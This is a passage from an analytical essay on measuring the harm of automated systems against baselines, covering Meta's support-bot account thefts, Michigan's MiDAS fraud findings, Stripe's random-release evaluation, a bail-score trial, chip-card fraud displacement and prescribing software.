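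The bug's age also affects how much of the harm to attribute to automation. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media, which had read Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months. Several months before 1 June could be earlier than the March rollout, so the faulty code might have been older than the assistant on Instagram, or thieves might have found it during early tests. If thieves could have reached the code without the assistant, some of the thefts belong in the baseline, and automation caused less of the harm. Automation caused nearly all of the harm if Meta wrote the code to serve the assistant, as its decision to remove both together suggests.

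### What courts and Meta's records could settle

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the 2026 thefts. Isgur's lawsuit concerns Facebook users who lost their accounts before the assistant existed. The dispute is over whether Meta kept the promises in its own terms of service, which would make those promises a kind of fixed standard. A federal judge dismissed the claims in January 2026 because the users had not identified a promise that Meta broke, but he allowed them to try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit*, 2026). In July, Yuan (2026) reported in *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* that the judge expected the new version to proceed. If it succeeds, it may establish that Meta owes hacked users some help, but it would not establish how many thefts are acceptable in providing that help.

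Meta could settle most of the open comparisons itself. In 2024 the attorneys general asked it for the number of account takeovers over the previous five years, their suspected causes, and the staffing of the teams that dealt with them. If those records were extended to mid-2026 and broken down by the thief's method, they would provide the historical baseline and show whether thefts by other methods fell while the flaw was open. The date the faulty code went live would show whether it was introduced with the assistant. Comparing the assistant with no service would also require knowing how many locked-out owners regained access through it, how long they had waited, and how many it turned away.

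None of these would show how often thieves had stolen accounts through the old forms or the human agents, because Meta may never have known. To find out, Meta would have to copy the Princeton study. It could open several hundred accounts of its own and pay testers to try to steal them through the old forms, the paid human support and the repaired assistant, using the same story each time. Other testers could play owners whose email address a thief has changed, so that a process that refuses everybody does not score best.

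## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud accusations

Meta's old support process left almost no record of how often thieves got through it. There is better evidence about automation at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, because the agency later re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings and published how many it reversed. In October 2013 the agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding, add a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee looking at the case.

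### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what their employers reported. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Lawson (2020), the federal judge in a lawsuit brought by five accused claimants, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, described what happened next. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they didn't answer, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. It recorded the same thing if they gave certain multiple-choice answers, even when they had also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS, which Lawson called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", followed fixed rules written by the agency, and these could not establish what anyone had intended.

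The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take the claimant's tax refunds and part of their wages. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, because she had not answered a questionnaire it had posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She says she never saw the questionnaire.

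Some of the mismatches were false because employers often reported wages for a whole quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. If someone spent six weeks on benefits and then earned $6,000 in the rest of the quarter, spreading the wages over 13 weeks would show about $460 in each week, including the six without a job. One plaintiff's notice listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 in every week for almost three months.

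### What staff did before 2013

The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, described the old process fairly favorably in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Judge Lawson wrote that its forms had given specific facts and that its decisions had required human discretion. Claimants could reply in their own words, so somebody had to read the replies. The old form also warned that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, complained that staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, and recommended changing that culture.

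All this suggests that the old staff missed some fraud but accused relatively few honest people. But FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, argued that the agency was already treating unanswered questionnaires as fraud before the company got involved (Lawson, 2022, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*). The warning on the old form fits that argument.

The old process also made unfounded accusations. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes the case of David Vela, an electrician who learned he had been accused of fraud when a quarter of his pay began to disappear. The agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier, and a judge cleared him in April 2015. An advocate cited his case as an example of "robo-fraud", but if those dates are right, the notice went out by the spring of 2013, months before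 MiDAS started.

Another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, went through both processes. He answered three questionnaires in September 2012 and received no fraud finding for more than two years. In December 2014 an employee typed his handwritten answers into MiDAS, which closed the cases as fraud about four hours later. The agency eventually reversed the findings. Staff under the old process may have thought Pak was innocent, or they may never have reached his file. Nobody seems to have measured how often their findings were wrong, so the historical baseline has no known error rate.

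### The 93% and the 44%

The state reviewed the fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015 in stages. The well-known 93% figure comes from the first stage, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union publication, gives the counts behind it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the interim figures for cases with staff involvement, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones.

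| Review | Who decided | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, partial | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Computer, then some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

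The 93% and 85% rates are both real, but they come from different reviews. The 44% rate comes from the same review as the 85%, so comparing it with the 93% exaggerates the gap. If the final review included all the cases from the first, as seems likely, the agency reversed only about 74% of the automated findings it added later, so the first batch was evidently worse than the rest.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In those cases, MiDAS was right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud accusation that multiplied the debt. In other cases, the agency dropped findings based on spread-out wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't. A few people who had committed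 fraud presumably benefited. The reviews therefore measure whether the evidence supported a finding of fraud, not what each claimant actually did. That is still a reasonable test for a penalty this large, because an agency should have the evidence before imposing one.

Appeals suggest an even higher error rate but are harder to interpret. State auditors found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed. But people with good evidence are more likely to appeal, and the other 92% included cases that judges merely changed or sent back. The agency also did poorly in appeals that did not involve fraud, where judges upheld it only 21% of the time.

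### Why 44% is not the error rate of the old staff

The final review reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those involving staff. These rates don't compare the computer with people working independently, because MiDAS had started all 22,589 cases that went to an investigator. Staff could apply the same rules as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud, and they relied on its wage figures. In the May 2017 review, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement. Without those findings, the reversal rate among the remaining cases would have been about 20%. Most of the apparent human error in the 44% therefore came from a bad policy, which an office without computers could also have adopted.

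The agency also did not assign cases at random. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that the computer had referred some cases to an investigator, but did not give the rule for choosing them. An earlier announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), described the staff cases as ones that later included contact with the claimant. That could produce a large selection effect. A claimant who answers the phone can explain a mismatch or admit to fraud, while one who has moved house can do neither and gets a fraud finding by default. Staff may have had a lower error rate mainly because their cases had better evidence.

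It is also unclear which cases belong in the staff group. In May 2017 the agency put about 28,000 cases in that group, but the final review had 22,589. Individual cases are easy to misclassify. Staff opened the three cases against Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff, but the log shows that MiDAS moved them from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still gave the opinion that an examiner had made the findings.

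The investigators' cases are therefore not a concurrent control, since nobody was still using the old process. The gap between 85% and 44% is large enough that human involvement probably helped, but neither figure measures the error rate of the 2012 staff, who used different forms and were reluctant to find fraud at all. Their error rate could easily have been below 44%, or above it if they often treated silence as fraud.

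### Five times as many findings

Kruth reports that the agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average, so the average was about 5,000. We can separate the effect of volume from that of accuracy by assuming, for illustration, that the old process was wrong 44% of the time.

| Illustration | Findings a year | Share wrong | Wrong findings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
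| Old process | 5,000 | 44% | 2,200 |
| Same error rate at the 2014 volume | 26,000 | 44% | 11,440 |
| Automated error rate at the 2014 volume | 26,000 | 85% | 22,100 |

In the second row, the process is as accurate as before but produces more than 9,000 additional wrong findings a year. The agency would have had to cut its error rate to about 8.5% to make 26,000 findings with only 2,200 wrong. When automation multiplies accusations by five, the error rate has to fall to about a fifth of its earlier level to avoid harming more people.

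The true error rate of the old process is unknown, but the verdict on total harm doesn't depend on it. At 5,000 findings a year, the old process would have made about 9,200 in the 22 months that the reviews cover. The agency reversed 43,928, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. Even if the old staff had been wrong *every single time*, they would have produced only about a fifth as many false findings. (These are counts of findings. The number of people is lower, because some had more than one.)

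2014 was unusual because MiDAS also judged old cases, some from as far back as 2007. Government Technology quotes a CSG report from September 2014 that put these cases at a third of the agency's workload. The number of findings might have fallen once the backlog was gone, so projecting 26,000 a year into the future would be wrong. But the backlog doesn't excuse the harm already done, because the old process had left those people alone, and many of them would probably never have received a fraud notice without the automation.

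### Did MiDAS also catch more fraud?

The state had good reasons to want a new system. In 2011 Michigan's auditor general estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office had cost about $260 million. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that the office had failed to catch overpayments and fraud during the Great Recession, when it was flooded with claims. If staff were missing that much, 5,000 findings a year was too few, and a working system should have produced many more.

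The reviews give this argument some support. After all the reversals, 18,856 fraud findings still stood, or about 10,300 a year, which is roughly twice as many as the old process made in total, including its wrong ones. Part of the increase came from the backlog, and the agency was judging its own work, but MiDAS probably did catch more real fraud than the old process. It also produced more than two unsupported findings for every one that stood.

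In the summer of 2015 nobody could have read any of this from the rise itself. The number of findings depends on several things at once:

findings = (fraudulent claims × share caught) + (honest claims × share wrongly accused)

More fraud, better detection and more false accusations all raise the number of recorded fraud cases. Georgia had a similar rise at about the same time as Michigan, with its labour department detecting 2,882 cases of unemployment fraud in 2012 and 20,644 by 2014. Womack's *Improved detection prompts spike in unemployment fraud cases* presented this as good news. The money involved rose only fourfold, from $7.7 million to nearly $31 million, so the average case shrank from about $2,700 to $1,500. The average would fall if investigators had started to catch smaller frauds, but also if they had started to treat small reporting mistakes as fraud. Until Michigan reopened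 its files, it could have presented its own rise as a success too.

A fall in fraud findings is just as ambiguous. After the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions, it opened 4,506 investigations of the relevant kind in 2018 and 7,782 in 2019 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). Those numbers are close to the yearly average of fraud findings before automation, although not every investigation leads to a finding. The agency may have stopped accusing innocent people, gone back to missing guilty ones, or both. Re-examining the accused can reveal only false accusations. Measuring missed fraud would require a random check of unflagged claims, because the agency otherwise finds out about fraud only in claims it investigates (the selective labels problem).

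### The safer system the agency turned down

The agency had an alternative to both MiDAS and the old mainframe. CSG recommended that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner make them. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have weakened this safeguard. CSG also helped write the tender document, which required a system that could decide every type of case "without staff intervention".

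Adding an examiner would not have fixed the problem on its own. Investigators were involved in more than a third of the reviewed cases, and the agency still had to reverse 44% of those findings. Better rules would have prevented more harm. The agency could have asked employers for weekly wages before accusing anyone, and it could have stopped treating silence as proof of intent. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". These changes needed no new technology. In August 2015 the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions while keeping the rest of MiDAS. The best practicable alternative was therefore available, and it was much safer. It would mainly have required more staff time, and some fraud would probably have gone unpunished.

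MiDAS also failed a fixed standard. In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told Michigan's unemployment agency that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". Under that rule, a fully automatic finding was improper even if it was correct. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation that November.

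The courts mostly considered whether people had received proper notice and a hearing, and did not need to compare MiDAS with what came before. In one federal settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings, and the reviews led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court decided in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue for damages if the state had taken their property without due process. Michigan settled that case in October for $20 million. In the lawsuit against the agency's supervisors, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled for the supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of any clearly established law.

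Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on computer-detected mismatches. Bridge Michigan reported that the state also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency was still using MiDAS and designing its successor in December 2023, more than eight years after it switched off the automatic findings.

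## Card fraud: blocked payments and displaced attacks

Michigan could reopen its fraud files and check whether the evidence had justified each accusation, but a payment company can't do that with a card payment its software has blocked. When the software lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder usually notices it on a statement and disputes it, so the company learns of the mistake. When the software blocks a payment, no money moves and nobody has anything to dispute. This is the selective labels problem again, and it makes any comparison between a new fraud model and the old rules unfair.

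In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat described how the problem affected the payment company Stripe. In this account, Stripe trained a model at the end of 2013 to give every payment a fraud score, and blocked payments that scored above 50. A year later it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the results were much worse. The old model had been blocking the most obvious frauds, so the new one had hardly any confirmed examples of them to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat did not think this could explain such a large drop in performance.

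### Letting some suspected fraud through

Stripe's solution was to let a few suspicious payments through at random. The software scores each payment to decide whether to block it. Any payment it would normally block still has a small chance, such as 5%, of going through. The company records the score, the original decision and the chance of release, and waits to see whether the cardholder disputes the payment. It then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. At 5% the weight is 20, because each released payment represents 20 that the software would normally block.

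Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a processor picks at random 5% of the payments its model would block in a month and releases them. It releases 1,000 payments, and 300 turn out to be fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate for the whole month. Without the releases, the model would have blocked 20,000 payments, about 6,000 of them fraudulent and 14,000 honest. Because the sample is random, the processor can also calculate the margin of error. The true number of frauds is probably between 5,400 and 6,600.

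The same data show how much of all fraud the model catches. In Manapat's example, a model would block 100,000 of a million payments. The company releases 5,000 of these and finds 4,000 frauds, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below the cut-off and go through, and the company learns about them from disputes. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

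A fixed release rate wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little by letting it through. Stripe therefore released more of the payments just above the cut-off, where the model was least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. The calculation then uses a separate weight for each payment:

estimated frauds = sum of 1 / (chance of release), over all released payments that prove fraudulent

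A fraud that had a 20% chance of release counts as 5 frauds, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*.

### Comparing the model with the old rules

To find out whether its model is better than the old rules, the processor can run those rules in the background and record which payments they would have blocked. Suppose they would have blocked 400 of the 1,000 released payments, including 200 of the 300 frauds. With a weight of 20, these represent 8,000 payments, including 4,000 frauds. The old rules would also have blocked 5,000 payments that the model allowed, and disputes show that 1,000 of those were fraudulent. These 5,000 need no extra weight because all of them went through.

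| Process | Payments blocked | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Old rules | 13,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

The model stops 1,000 more frauds and refuses 6,000 more honest payments, so it is the better choice only if a fraud is worse than six refusals. Without the releases, the processor would know only about the 1,000 frauds that the old rules would have stopped and the model missed. It would have no record of the 2,000 frauds that only the model stops, or of the 10,000 honest payments that only the model refuses. The model would look worse at stopping fraud even though it is better, and the processor would not see that it refuses more honest payments.

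The processor can test any number of other models and cut-offs on the same released payments, as Manapat points out, while an ordinary split test covers only the versions that are running. The result is close to a counterfactual baseline, since both processes are applied to the same payments from the same month. But it leaves out any effect of the new model on the attacks themselves, because fraudsters might have sent different payments if the company had kept the old rules.

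### What the releases cost

The obvious cost is fraud that the company could have stopped. If the average fraud is $100, the 300 released frauds cost $30,000 a month. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for this purpose. Merchants normally lose the money after a dispute and may not know they are part of an experiment, so a processor that deliberately releases payments should cover the losses itself. The releases also let through 700 honest payments that the model would have refused, which offsets some of the cost.

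Thieves who try again cause a more technical problem. If a thief tries a card ten times and each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, there is a 40% chance that at least one payment goes through. The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent, and they are not. Manapat recommends making one random choice for the whole checkout session, so that either all the attempts go through or none do. A thief who starts a new session would still get another chance.

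Very large weights make the estimates unstable. A payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so a single one can sharply change a three-month average. Stripe's first attempt at continuous monitoring produced figures that fluctuated widely for this reason. The estimates also arrive late, because cardholders can take two months to notice a fraud. Disputes are an imperfect record of fraud, since some people never notice a small theft and others dispute purchases they really made.

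Companies' public claims about prevented fraud deserve similar care. Stripe's *Updates to Radar pricing (January 2027)* says that the company blocked $110 billion of fraud in a year. That is nearly 6% of the $1.9 trillion in annual payments mentioned in Stripe's *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)*. In the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the figures for prevented and successful card fraud add up to about 0.2% of card spending. Stripe's customers sell mainly online, where fraud is more common, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that the two organisations are counting different things. If a thief tries ten times to buy the same $500 television, a company could report $5,000 of prevented fraud by counting every attempt, or $500 by counting the television once. In the invented example, a company that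 counted every blocked payment as fraud would report 20,000 frauds instead of 6,000.

Stripe also says that over three years it halved false positives, meaning honest payments that it wrongly blocked. That would be a more useful achievement than a large total of blocked payments. But to measure false positives, a company has to find out which blocked payments were honest, and releasing a random sample of them is one of the few good ways to do that.

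### A court that randomised the advice

Courts have the same problem of missing outcomes, but a court could hardly release a random 5% of the defendants whom a judge had considered too risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore randomised only the advice that judges received in Dane County, Wisconsin.

At a first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay it and go free. The recommendation came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The researchers analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. In each, the judge had a 50% chance of seeing the recommendation, and the defendant did not know whether the judge had seen it. The researchers recorded new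 criminal activity in 25% of cases.

The trial can measure whether the advice helps even though nobody sees what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment means the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. Suppose judges with the score give signature bonds to 50 such people in every 100 cases, and judges without it give them to 47. The judges with the score must then have imposed unnecessary bail on three fewer people per 100 cases, however many such people there were in total.

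Judges who saw the score's recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The score did not significantly change how often they imposed unnecessary bail or released someone who went on to commit a crime. Judges working without the score departed from what it would have recommended in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the score was harsher.

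The trial gives only upper and lower limits on how the score would have performed alone, but these were narrow enough to show that it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges did. The number of future offenders released generally did not differ significantly between the two. Judges alone were the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better, and the researchers found no weighting under which the score alone was clearly better.

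The score was roughly harmless as advice but would have been too harsh as a replacement for judges. These results are provisional because they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same information, and its decisions were also harsher than the judges'. Current models are much more capable, but they would still not have any information a judge picks up in the courtroom.

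Random release gives a payment company more information than this trial could give the court, because it reveals each process's error rate as well as the difference between them. Neither design shows how people change their behaviour once they learn how the new process works. That was a minor worry in Dane County, where defendants did not know which version they faced, but it is a bigger one for card fraud, because thieves quickly find out which payments succeed.

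### Chip cards in the United States

The best-known example of card thieves changing their behaviour followed the introduction of chip cards, which involved no AI. A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copy is almost useless at a terminal that requires the chip. American banks and shops began to adopt chips in large numbers around October 2015, when the card networks changed their rules on who pays for fraud to encourage merchants to accept chip cards.

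*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve report (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), used a survey of card networks to compare the years before and after the change. Chip payments rose from 3.2% of legitimate in-person spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.05bn | $2.62bn | −14% |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | −21% |
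| Remote fraud (online, phone and post) | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | +35% |
| Total | $7.07bn | $7.48bn | +6% |

Fraud in shops fell by $770 million, but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the total went up. Measuring only the protected channel, in this case shops, overstates the gain because it counts a fraud as prevented even if the thief then commits it elsewhere.

Americans were also shopping online more, so remote fraud would probably have risen without any displacement. The report gives fraud rates as well as amounts, so we can roughly correct for this growth. Remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have raised remote fraud to about $3.77 billion if the rate had stayed at its 2015 level of 15.45 cents per $100. The other $0.80 billion of the 2016 total came from a rise in the rate to 18.71 cents per $100. In shops, a lower rate reduced fraud by about $0.88 billion. If displacement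 caused all of the increase in the remote rate, thieves recovered online about nine tenths of what they lost in shops.

Fraud had been growing fast before the chips arrived. In a separate survey of banks, fraud on card payments rose from $3.69 billion in 2012 to $6.11 billion in 2015, or about 18% a year. Gerdes and colleagues also suggest that online criminals were becoming more numerous and more skilled. Without the chips, some of the increase in the remote rate might therefore still have happened, and in-person fraud might have kept rising too. How we judge the first year of chips depends on which of these trends the baseline includes.

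| Baseline for 2016 | Expected fraud | Actual fraud compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount as in 2015 | $7.07bn | $0.4bn more |
| Same rates as in 2015, with 2016 spending | about $7.6bn | $0.1bn less |
| Growth of 18%, as in 2012–2015 | about $8.4bn | $0.9bn less |

The historical baseline makes the change look like a small failure, and the other two make it look neutral or like a considerable success. Crediting the chips with the whole $0.9 billion seems generous, since they handled only about a quarter of in-person spending that year. That baseline also combines two surveys, and the 2012 figure is a single month multiplied by twelve. Gerdes and colleagues warn against concluding much from two years of data. Their figures also leave out payments that banks blocked, so they would miss thieves who moved online and failed there.

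There is some evidence for displacement besides the timing. Before the American change, Sullivan (2013) observed in *The U.S. adoption of computer-chip payment cards* that fraud in other countries had moved to channels with weaker security. A prediction based on that pattern is more convincing than an explanation devised afterwards, but the growth of online shopping would also have made it come true.

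Because banks sent out chip cards gradually, they could have measured the effect better by choosing at random which customers got chips first, then counting all fraud on each card, online as well as in shops. That count would have included fraud by thieves who stole the same card's number and used it online instead. But, as with the divided help desk, thieves who moved to customers without chips would have made the chips look more effective than they were.

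### Who ended up with the losses

Later figures cast doubt on the claim that chips reduced fraud in shops. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) looked at ordinary debit cards on the networks that traditionally handled payments with a signature. The rate of counterfeit fraud on these payments has not fallen since the change, while the rates of lost-and-stolen-card fraud and of in-person fraud as a whole have risen. These payments are only part of the market, so the finding doesn't contradict the fall in counterfeiting across all cards in 2016. But it does mean that, for these cards, there was no overall reduction in shop fraud for displacement to offset.

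A chip makes a card hard to copy, but it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen card unless the terminal also asks for a PIN. According to the Atlanta Fed (2020), only 21% of in-person card payments in the US used both a chip and a PIN in 2018, while Britain, France and Australia used both as standard. In the 2015 bank survey, in-person fraud cost 3.99 cents per $100 on payments and withdrawals with a PIN, and 12.78 cents on payments without one. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because Americans used PINs for debit cards and cash machines but hardly ever for credit cards. Even so, chips with PINs were probably the best practicable alternative, and British banks had begun introducing them twelve years earlier.

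Hayashi also found that in-person fraud losses on these debit cards fell for the banks that issue them but rose for merchants and cardholders. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows a similar shift across all debit payments at large banks. From 2011 to 2023, total fraud losses rose from 7.8 to 17.6 cents per $100, while the banks' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The banks' own losses therefore hardly changed, rising from about 4.7 to 5.0 cents per $100, but everyone else's rose from about 3.1 to 12.6 cents, including cardholders' losses, which rose from almost nothing to nearly 4 cents.

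A bank that judged its fraud controls by its own losses would therefore think that little had changed, even though total losses had more than doubled. The controls aren't to blame for all of that increase, because some of it reflects the growth of remote shopping, which has a higher fraud rate and rose from 9.6% of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. But an evaluation should count the losses of everyone who pays for fraud, or it will treat losses passed on to others as prevented.

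### British fraud moves online and abroad

British banks began to introduce chip and PIN in October 2003. At first the gains were clearly larger than the displacement. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2005) published industry figures showing that total card fraud fell from £252.6 million in the first half of 2004 to £219.4 million in the first half of 2005. Remote fraud rose by £20.4 million, while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if the whole increase in remote fraud was displaced from other card fraud, it offset less than two fifths of the fall.

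By 2008, card fraud had reached £609.9 million, up from £504 million in 2004, and remote fraud made up 54% of it. As a share of card spending, however, total fraud had fallen from 0.14% to 0.12%, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Electronic Payments International reported that losses from remote fraud had grown by 243% since 2001, less than half the 524% growth in online shopping.

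Those two percentages show that online shopping grew enough to account for the whole increase in remote fraud, but they don't show how much fraud moved online. Some may have moved, because remote fraud might have grown even more slowly if thieves could still have used copied cards in British shops. The comparison is also uneven, since remote fraud includes phone and mail orders and the shopping figure does not.

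Counterfeit cards provide stronger evidence of displacement. American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* reported that counterfeit fraud at British tills fell from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million a few years later. But counterfeit fraud on British cards worldwide rose from £129.7 million in 2004 to £169.8 million in 2008. Thieves were copying the magnetic stripes in Britain and using the duplicates in countries that did not yet have chips. The growth of online shopping seems unlikely to explain that rise. A bank that looked only at British tills would have reported a fall of about 70%, although counterfeit fraud on British cards had grown by 31% overall.

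This displacement shrank as other countries adopted chips, which left thieves fewer places to use the copies. By 2025, counterfeit fraud on British cards had fallen to £4.7 million. A comparison that stopped in 2008 would have greatly underestimated how much chips would reduce counterfeiting in the long term.

### Fewer pounds per fraud, but more frauds

Remote fraud has not disappeared in the same way. UK Finance gives the following figures for British cards.

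| Measure | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase fraud, losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchase fraud, cases | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| All card fraud, losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| All card fraud, cases | 1.82m | 3.78m |
| Card fraud per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Fraud losses fell per pound spent on cards and fell slightly in total, but the number of cases doubled. Each case is a card, so one person can account for several. Banks refund almost all of these losses, so the number of cases is a better guide to how many people had to cancel cards and deal with the fraud. Readers of the same report can reach opposite verdicts, depending on whether they care about the money lost or the number of people affected.

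One reason for the change is that criminals have adapted to one-time passcodes, which banks send to a customer's phone to confirm online payments. UK Finance says criminals trick people into revealing these codes, then use them to make a single purchase or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet. The software checks the code correctly, but a thief has entered it. UK Finance credits the extra checks with reducing the average loss, which fell from £300 to £132 for remote purchases. The consumer group Which? suggests the average may also have fallen because fraudsters choose smaller payments to avoid the banks' fraud detection. If so, part of the fall came from thieves evading the software.

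A similar pattern appears in payments that customers make directly from their bank accounts through other companies' apps and websites. Open Banking (2026), which runs the British system for these payments, reported that the average fraud fell to £676 in early 2026 while cases became more frequent. Banks told it anecdotally that manipulating customers was still the main method.

Criminals can also avoid the checks by persuading customers to send the money themselves. In 2025, losses from unauthorised payments fell by £41 million, while losses from payments that customers were tricked into making rose by £92 million. A bank that counted only unauthorised payments would have reported an improvement in a year when total losses rose. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says in the same report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62%, while attacks using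 malware or remote access to a victim's computer declined. That fits criminals moving from breaking into accounts to deceiving their owners, much as Meta's recovery assistant gave thieves an easier route than stealing passwords. But BioCatch has a commercial interest in the threat, and better detection would also increase the number of attempts it counts.

The £92 million can't all be treated as displacement. UK Finance records a scam when somebody confirms it, which for an investment or romance scam can be years after the first payment, so some of the 2025 losses began before the latest controls. Banks say they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, up 11% in a year. Like the rise in Michigan's fraud findings, that increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or more mistakes.

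Random release would be much less useful against these scams than against stolen cards. Stripe could wait two months for disputes, but the victim of an investment scam may believe in the investment for years, and the bank would record the released payment as honest until the victim found out. A release is also more harmful, because a customer whom the bank deliberately allows to pay a suspected fraudster could lose most of their savings, while the owner of a stolen card number usually gets a refund after some trouble. In the first year of Britain's compulsory refund rules, victims got back 88% of covered losses, so a bank that ran such an experiment would have to promise to refund the rest.

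## Prescribing software in three children's hospitals

Hospitals record every death whichever process is in use, so they don't have the payment company's problem of missing outcomes. But it can still be hard to tell whether a new system made patients less safe. Between 2005 and 2010, three American children's hospitals published before-and-after comparisons of much the same prescribing software. One found that mortality had more than doubled, another that it had stayed about the same, and the third that it had fallen by a fifth.

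The software is called *computerised physician order entry*, or order entry for short. Before it arrived, doctors wrote drug orders by hand or told them to a nurse. With order entry, the doctor logs in, finds the patient and enters the drug, dose, frequency and length of treatment. The software checks the order for problems such as allergies and sends it to the nurse and the pharmacy. The doctor still chooses the treatment, and the software automates only the checking and delivery of orders. Hospitals bought it mainly to prevent medication errors.

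### Three before and after studies

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced computerised order entry hospital-wide over six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care. They expected the software to have reduced mortality, but it rose from 2.80% in the 13 months before the launch to 6.57% in the five months after it. Thirty-six children died in those five months, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate.

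Han and colleagues then adjusted for other things that affected a child's chance of dying. The odds of death (the number who die divided by the number who survive) were still 3.28 times as high after the launch as before it, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

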